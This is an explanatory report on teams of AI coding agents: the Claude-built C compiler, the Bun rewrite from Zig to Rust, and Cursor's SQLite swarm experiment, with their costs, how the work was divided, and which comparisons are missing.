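In February 2026, Carlini, a researcher at Anthropic, described a project in which agents successfully chose their own tasks. In *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*, he explains how 16 agents, all running on Claude Opus 4.6, wrote a compiler. An agent claimed a task by adding a small file named after the task to a shared folder. If two agents claimed the same task, Git forced the second to pick another.

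Cursor had failed with a team of similar size. One likely reason is that its agents all competed for a single file, whereas in the compiler project, claiming a task blocked only that task. The compiler agents also had a ready-made list of work, because existing test suites contained hundreds of separate tests and each agent could work on a different failing test.

This stopped working when the agents tried to compile the Linux kernel, which was effectively one enormous test. All 16 agents ran into the same bug, fixed it and overwrote each other's changes. Carlini solved this by having GCC, an established compiler, compile most of the kernel's files, while the new compiler handled a random selection. If the kernel then failed, the bug was in that selection, so agents with different selections could work on different bugs. As in the experiments on self-claimed tasks, someone had to divide the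 work well before the agents could share it.

Carlini also gave some agents permanent jobs, such as removing duplicate code, improving speed or writing documentation. They differed only in their instructions.

The project took two weeks and cost just under $20,000. The compiler has 100,000 lines of code, can build Linux for three families of processors, and passes 99% of most compiler test suites. It relies on GCC for a small step in starting Linux on x86 processors, and its own tools for the last steps of producing a program were unreliable. The programs it produces are slower than GCC's, even with all of GCC's optimisations off. Late in the project, new features often broke old ones, so Carlini added automatic checks to prevent this, but he could not fix several of the remaining faults.

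The team was not compared with a single agent. One agent working through the same sessions at the same pace would have needed about 32 weeks, so the team may have been worth using for its speed alone.

### Rewriting Bun

In mid-2026, Anthropic used a larger team of agents to translate Bun, a program that runs JavaScript code, from the programming language Zig to Rust. The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun’s rapid Rust rewrite with AI?* quotes engineer Jarred Sumner's account of the early problems. Agents sharing one copy of the code ran Git commands that hid or discarded each other's unfinished work. Sumner banned these commands and divided the work among four copies of the code, with 16 agents on each. A workflow set up in advance ran the agents.

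The team wrote a million lines of code in less than two weeks. According to Anthropic, the new version passed all of Bun's existing tests before it replaced the old one. After the replacement, nineteen features or behaviours that used to work turned out to be broken, and all have since been fixed. Willison (2026) quotes a cost of about $165,000 at public prices.

Translating a program into another programming language suits this kind of team unusually well. Unlike most projects, Bun's translation started with an existing program that defined what the new one should do, and with tests that work whatever language the program is written in. Those tests contain about a million individual checks.

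### Cursor's test of different models

Cursor came closer to a controlled experiment in July 2026. Lin's *Agent swarms and the new model economics* compares an old and a new version of Cursor's system, each of which built a copy of SQLite, a widely used database program, from its 835-page manual. Both versions used the same models and had the same time limit. Cursor graded the results with millions of queries that the agents had never seen.

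Both versions used planners and workers. In the new one, a neutral agent settled conflicting edits, planners recorded their decisions in shared documents, and several reviewers examined the work from different angles. After four hours, teams using the new version had passed 73% to 85% of the tests, compared with 11% to 77% for the old version. All the new teams later reached 100%. With the model Grok 4.5, the old version produced over 70,000 conflicting edits in less than two hours, while the new one produced fewer than 1,000 in four hours. Organisation clearly made a difference, but Cursor changed too many things at once to show which changes helped.

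The Decoder's *Cursor's agent swarm suggests cheaper models can handle most coding* gives the costs of the new version from Cursor's chart:

| Planner | Workers | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Composer 2.5 | $1,339 |
| Grok 4.5 | Grok 4.5 | $1,928 |
| Claude Fable 5 | Composer 2.5 | $2,234 |
| GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.5 | $10,565 |

Composer 2.5 is Cursor's own inexpensive model. Lin argues that a large project needs a top model only for a few decisions, and that cheaper models can then follow the plan. In the cheapest run, the workers used the vast majority of the tokens but cost only $411.

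The GPT-5.5 team used 14.7 billion tokens and the Opus team 2.6 billion, according to The Decoder. The GPT-5.5 team cost 7.9 times as much and used 5.7 times as many tokens, so most of the difference in total cost came from token use. The Decoder nevertheless attributes the cost gap between the two teams' workers almost entirely to token prices. A different plan or an unlucky run could have caused the higher token use, and Cursor reports only one run of each combination.

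The test also doesn't show whether a team was necessary. Lin describes the GPT-5.5 run as GPT-5.5 "alone", but that model filled both roles in a team. Cursor also ran Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 on their own, for $5,153 and $20,057 respectively, but graded the results only informally. These runs probably also used teams in which one model filled every role.

*Cursor Agent Swarms*, an outside commentary, points out that this was a single task with an exceptionally thorough test suite. SQLite's source code is also public, so the models had probably seen it in training even though Cursor withheld it during the test. The agents that built Carlini's compiler had no internet access, but they had likewise probably learned from existing compilers in training.

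### How companies choose their teams

This table compares five of the teams:

| Team | Who assigned the work | How members differed | How results were checked | Reported cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's research system | Lead agent | Model and instructions | Language-model judge, human testers | About 15 times the tokens of a chat |
| Cursor's browser | Planners | Instructions, sometimes model | Agents fixed errors as they arose | Trillions of tokens |
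| Anthropic's compiler | Agents chose tasks | Instructions | Test suites, comparison with GCC | Just under $20,000 |
| Bun | Workflow set up in advance | Mainly instructions | Existing tests, code review | About $165,000 |
| Cursor's SQLite copy | Planners | Instructions, and model in two of four runs | Hidden tests, manual review | $1,339 to $10,565 |

As of early December 2026, no public account appears to describe a deployed system that selects subteams bottom-up. The closest example is from Cursor, whose engineers designed the roles first, then chose a model for each by watching how the models worked.

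Testing whole teams on projects of this size is expensive. The five models in Cursor's SQLite test could form 25 combinations of planner and worker. Lin would like to test them all, but running each once would cost about $33,000, even at the lowest price in the test. The cheaper methods in earlier sections mostly select models that answer short questions separately, and their results may not apply to agents that spend days changing the same code.

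### Interested parties and missing comparisons

Each of these companies has a commercial interest in what it reports. Anthropic earns more when customers use more tokens. Cognition sold a single agent when it argued against teams, and it was also selling a team by the time it revised its position. Cursor makes Composer 2.5, and its new owner, SpaceX, also owns the developer of Grok. The three cheapest teams in the SQLite test therefore all used a model from the same corporate group.

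The companies chose which projects to report, so a reader can't tell how many similar ones failed, though the published figures may still be accurate. The problems they describe are more credible than the successes, because a company has little reason to invent problems. Agents overwrote each other's work at both Anthropic and Cursor, with different models and on different projects, so a firm that sets up its own team of agents should expect the same.

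None of the accounts compares a team with a single agent over several runs, using the same model and budget for both. Repeating the compiler project five times with a team and five times with a single agent would cost about $200,000, and each single-agent attempt might take more than seven months. A firm could run the comparison for much less money on a small part of its own project.

These projects are also far from typical. The Decoder cites a study from late 2025 in which 68% of agents in production took at most ten steps before a person intervened. Work that short leaves little to divide among several agents.
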